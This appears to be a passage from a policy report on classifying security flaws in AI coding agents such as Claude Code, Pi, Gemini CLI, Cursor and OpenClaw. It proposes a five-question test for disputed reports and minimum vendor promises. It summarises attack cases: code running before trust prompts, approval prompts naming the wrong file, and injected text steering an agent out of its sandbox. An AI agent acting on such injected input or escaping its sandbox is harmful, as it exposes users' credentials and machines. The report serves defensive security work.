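OpenClaw's documented boundaries also affect how severe a flaw is considered to be. OpenClaw's *Incident response* rates a verified bypass of a trust boundary as high if it has few preconditions, and as critical if it needs no login and has a severe effect. Hardening gaps with no demonstrated bypass are rated low, and the developers may mention them only in release notes, without a CVE record.

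The drawback is that a reporter can't connect an impact to a boundary that the maker never documented. TrustFall would fail this requirement no matter how misleading the prompts were. GhostApproval might also fail, because OpenClaw excludes attacks that rely on symbolic links already planted in trusted local folders, unless the reporter shows how an untrusted party could put them there. A downloaded repository might satisfy that condition, but the wording is ambiguous.

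OpenClaw lists a separate place to report problems with its trust and threat model. Other makers could copy this, since a complaint that a security boundary is in the wrong place needs a different response from a report that someone has crossed it.

### Official guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), groups the risks under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The company TinyFish quotes the guidance's main instruction, which is to assume agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

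According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and say organisations should ideally use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the common practice of running a coding agent on a developer's own machine with access to all the developer's credentials. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added advice on monitoring agents live, logging their actions and having a way to stop them.

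This advice supports the isolation view's practical recommendation to limit the damage an agent can do instead of relying on it to behave safely. It is more useful to an organisation deciding where to run an agent than to a maker deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability.

### Five questions for a disputed report

The following test is a synthesis of these proposals and the arguments in the earlier disputes. No organisation has adopted it.

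1. Which boundary had the maker promised to enforce?
2. Who controlled the input that caused the behaviour?
3. What did the user know when making the decision?
4. What access did the attacker gain that the attacker had previously lacked?
5. Did the default settings expose the user?

If an attacker crossed a promised boundary, the flaw is a vulnerability, and the other answers mainly affect its severity. If the maker promised no such boundary, the other answers show whether the user had a fair chance to avoid the harm. The maker should at least warn users publicly, even if it doesn't call the flaw a vulnerability, when a stranger controlled the input and gained new access, the user lacked accurate information, and the default left the user exposed.

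The question about access uses FIRST's comparison of the attacker's position before and after the attack, whereas Pi's developers start from what the local user could already do.

| Case | Promised boundary | Who controlled the input | What the user knew | What the attacker gained | Exposed by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code starting MCP servers before the trust decision | No project code runs until the user accepts | Repository's author | The trust prompt was still waiting for an answer | Code running as the user | Yes |
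| Pi loading extensions without asking | None | Repository's author | No prompt, only general warnings | Code running as the user | Yes |
| GhostApproval in Claude Code | Disputed | Repository's author | The wrong file name | A change to a file outside the project | Yes, once the folder was trusted |
| Gemini CLI trusting folders in headless runs | Unclear | Anyone who could propose a change | Nobody was present | Code running on the build machine | Yes |
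| Cursor's sandbox flaws | Commands stay inside the sandbox | Whoever wrote the text that steered the agent | The sandbox was supposed to confine commands | Access outside the sandbox | Yes, although the sandbox is on by default |

In all five cases an outsider controlled the input and gained access, and the attack worked under the default settings. Most of the argument has been about how the cases differ, which is in what the maker had promised and what the user knew. Default settings matter more in cases such as the Docker service, which is exposed only if Claude Code's users expose it.

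### Where the three views still disagree

People who answer the five questions identically can still classify a flaw differently, depending on where they think the security boundary belongs.

| Case | The trust decision is the boundary | Only isolation is a boundary | Approval must be informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code before the trust decision | Vulnerability | Failed safeguard | Vulnerability |
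| Pi extensions | Vulnerability | Missing safeguard | Vulnerability |
| GhostApproval in Claude Code | The user's responsibility | Not a boundary failure unless the edit escaped a sandbox | Vulnerability |
| Gemini CLI default | Vulnerability, if silence doesn't count as trust | Vulnerability if the project had set up a sandbox | Vulnerability |
| Cursor's sandbox flaws | Vulnerability, because the sandbox is a separate promise | Vulnerability | Vulnerability |

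The three views fully agree only about the flaws in Cursor's sandbox. Anthropic, the main defender of the trust-decision view, has published a CVE record for an escape from Claude Code's sandbox, although someone could stretch that view to excuse even sandbox flaws by arguing that the developer had trusted a malicious repository.

The Gemini CLI entry under isolation depends on how the project set up its build. Google's CVE record describes a command that ran before the sandbox started, which would be an isolation failure for any project that relied on a sandbox, but not for a project that didn't have one.

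The disagreement over the label makes little practical difference for the Pi extensions. Supporters of isolation can still call the trust prompt a safeguard, but the other four answers all support warning users, and Pi's developers published an advisory.

Whether users get a fix and a public record for GhostApproval depends on which view is adopted. Applying the five questions narrows the dispute to whether trusting a folder excuses a later prompt that names the wrong file, an error only the harness could have detected.

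### Vendors that promise very little

One objection to judging vendors by their promises is that they can avoid blame by making none. If a vendor documents every prompt as a convenience and every sandbox as a best effort, researchers will have no promise to cite.

The four questions that don't mention promises are a partial answer. The CVE Program's rules also help because they recognise implicit as well as explicit security policies. But a determined vendor could still reject reports, leaving users to rely on outsiders to record the flaws.

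Gertler and colleagues think their harness record is most likely to spread through institutions that require it for purchases and leaderboards that require it for inclusion. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the US government formalised under an executive order, as evidence that even partial disclosure can make software easier to audit. Vendors may regard their harness designs as trade secrets, but the record need not reveal source code or private prompts.

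The same buyers could insist on minimum promises. The five cases suggest a short list:

- Nothing in a project takes effect until someone has accepted it.
- A headless run treats the absence of an answer as a refusal.
- An approval prompt shows the real target of the action.
- A sandbox that is on confines everything the documentation says it confines.

None of these requirements depends on a model that can resist prompt injection, and a researcher can test each one. Developers of products without approval prompts, such as Pi, might reasonably object to promising anything about them, so that requirement should apply only to products that have them.

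Companies have a commercial reason to agree. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the comments NIST received on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that security concerns were holding back adoption. They also thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting, and they wanted the government to offer guidance and promote standards.

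Minimum promises would probably be added to existing rules. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request in the filings, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was for NIST to extend its current frameworks to agents instead of building a new regime. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST has already published a concept paper on sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings from December 2027, but regulators will still have to decide what that means for an agent.

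Large buyers may not ask for what individual developers need. OpenClaw now receives help from companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent, and its founder writes that most of the recent hardening addresses threats in shared installations, which most users never face. Some of it removed features for people who run the program alone on one machine. A volunteer project may also be unable to afford what buyers demand. OpenClaw, for example, has no bug bounty and no budget for paid reports.

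### Promises that go out of date

A written boundary can also become inaccurate as the product changes. An early version of OpenClaw's security policy had three exclusions, and a later one had 18. The early version excluded all prompt injection attacks, while the later one covers those that get past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Under the old wording, the developers could have rejected a report that they would now accept.

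An outdated list can itself be a security flaw. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, OpenClaw's guard on sensitive settings failed because a list that the developers maintained by hand had not kept up with the product.

Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the harness description from the actual configuration and publishing it with each release, because a document that people maintain separately soon goes stale. A generated description would stay accurate, but it could not replace a promise. In June 2026, Claude Code again began running a repository's program before the trust prompt. A generated description could at best have recorded this behaviour, and someone would have had to compare it with an unchanged promise to recognise the fault.

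General promises need fewer updates than detailed ones. The rule "Nothing in a folder takes effect until the user accepts" also covers features that nobody has built yet, whereas a list of protected files has to grow with the product. But people may argue about a general rule's exceptions, such as the one setting that Pi reads before the user has answered. Pi's developers document this exception, and other makers could similarly publish a general rule with a dated list of the places where their product doesn't yet follow it.
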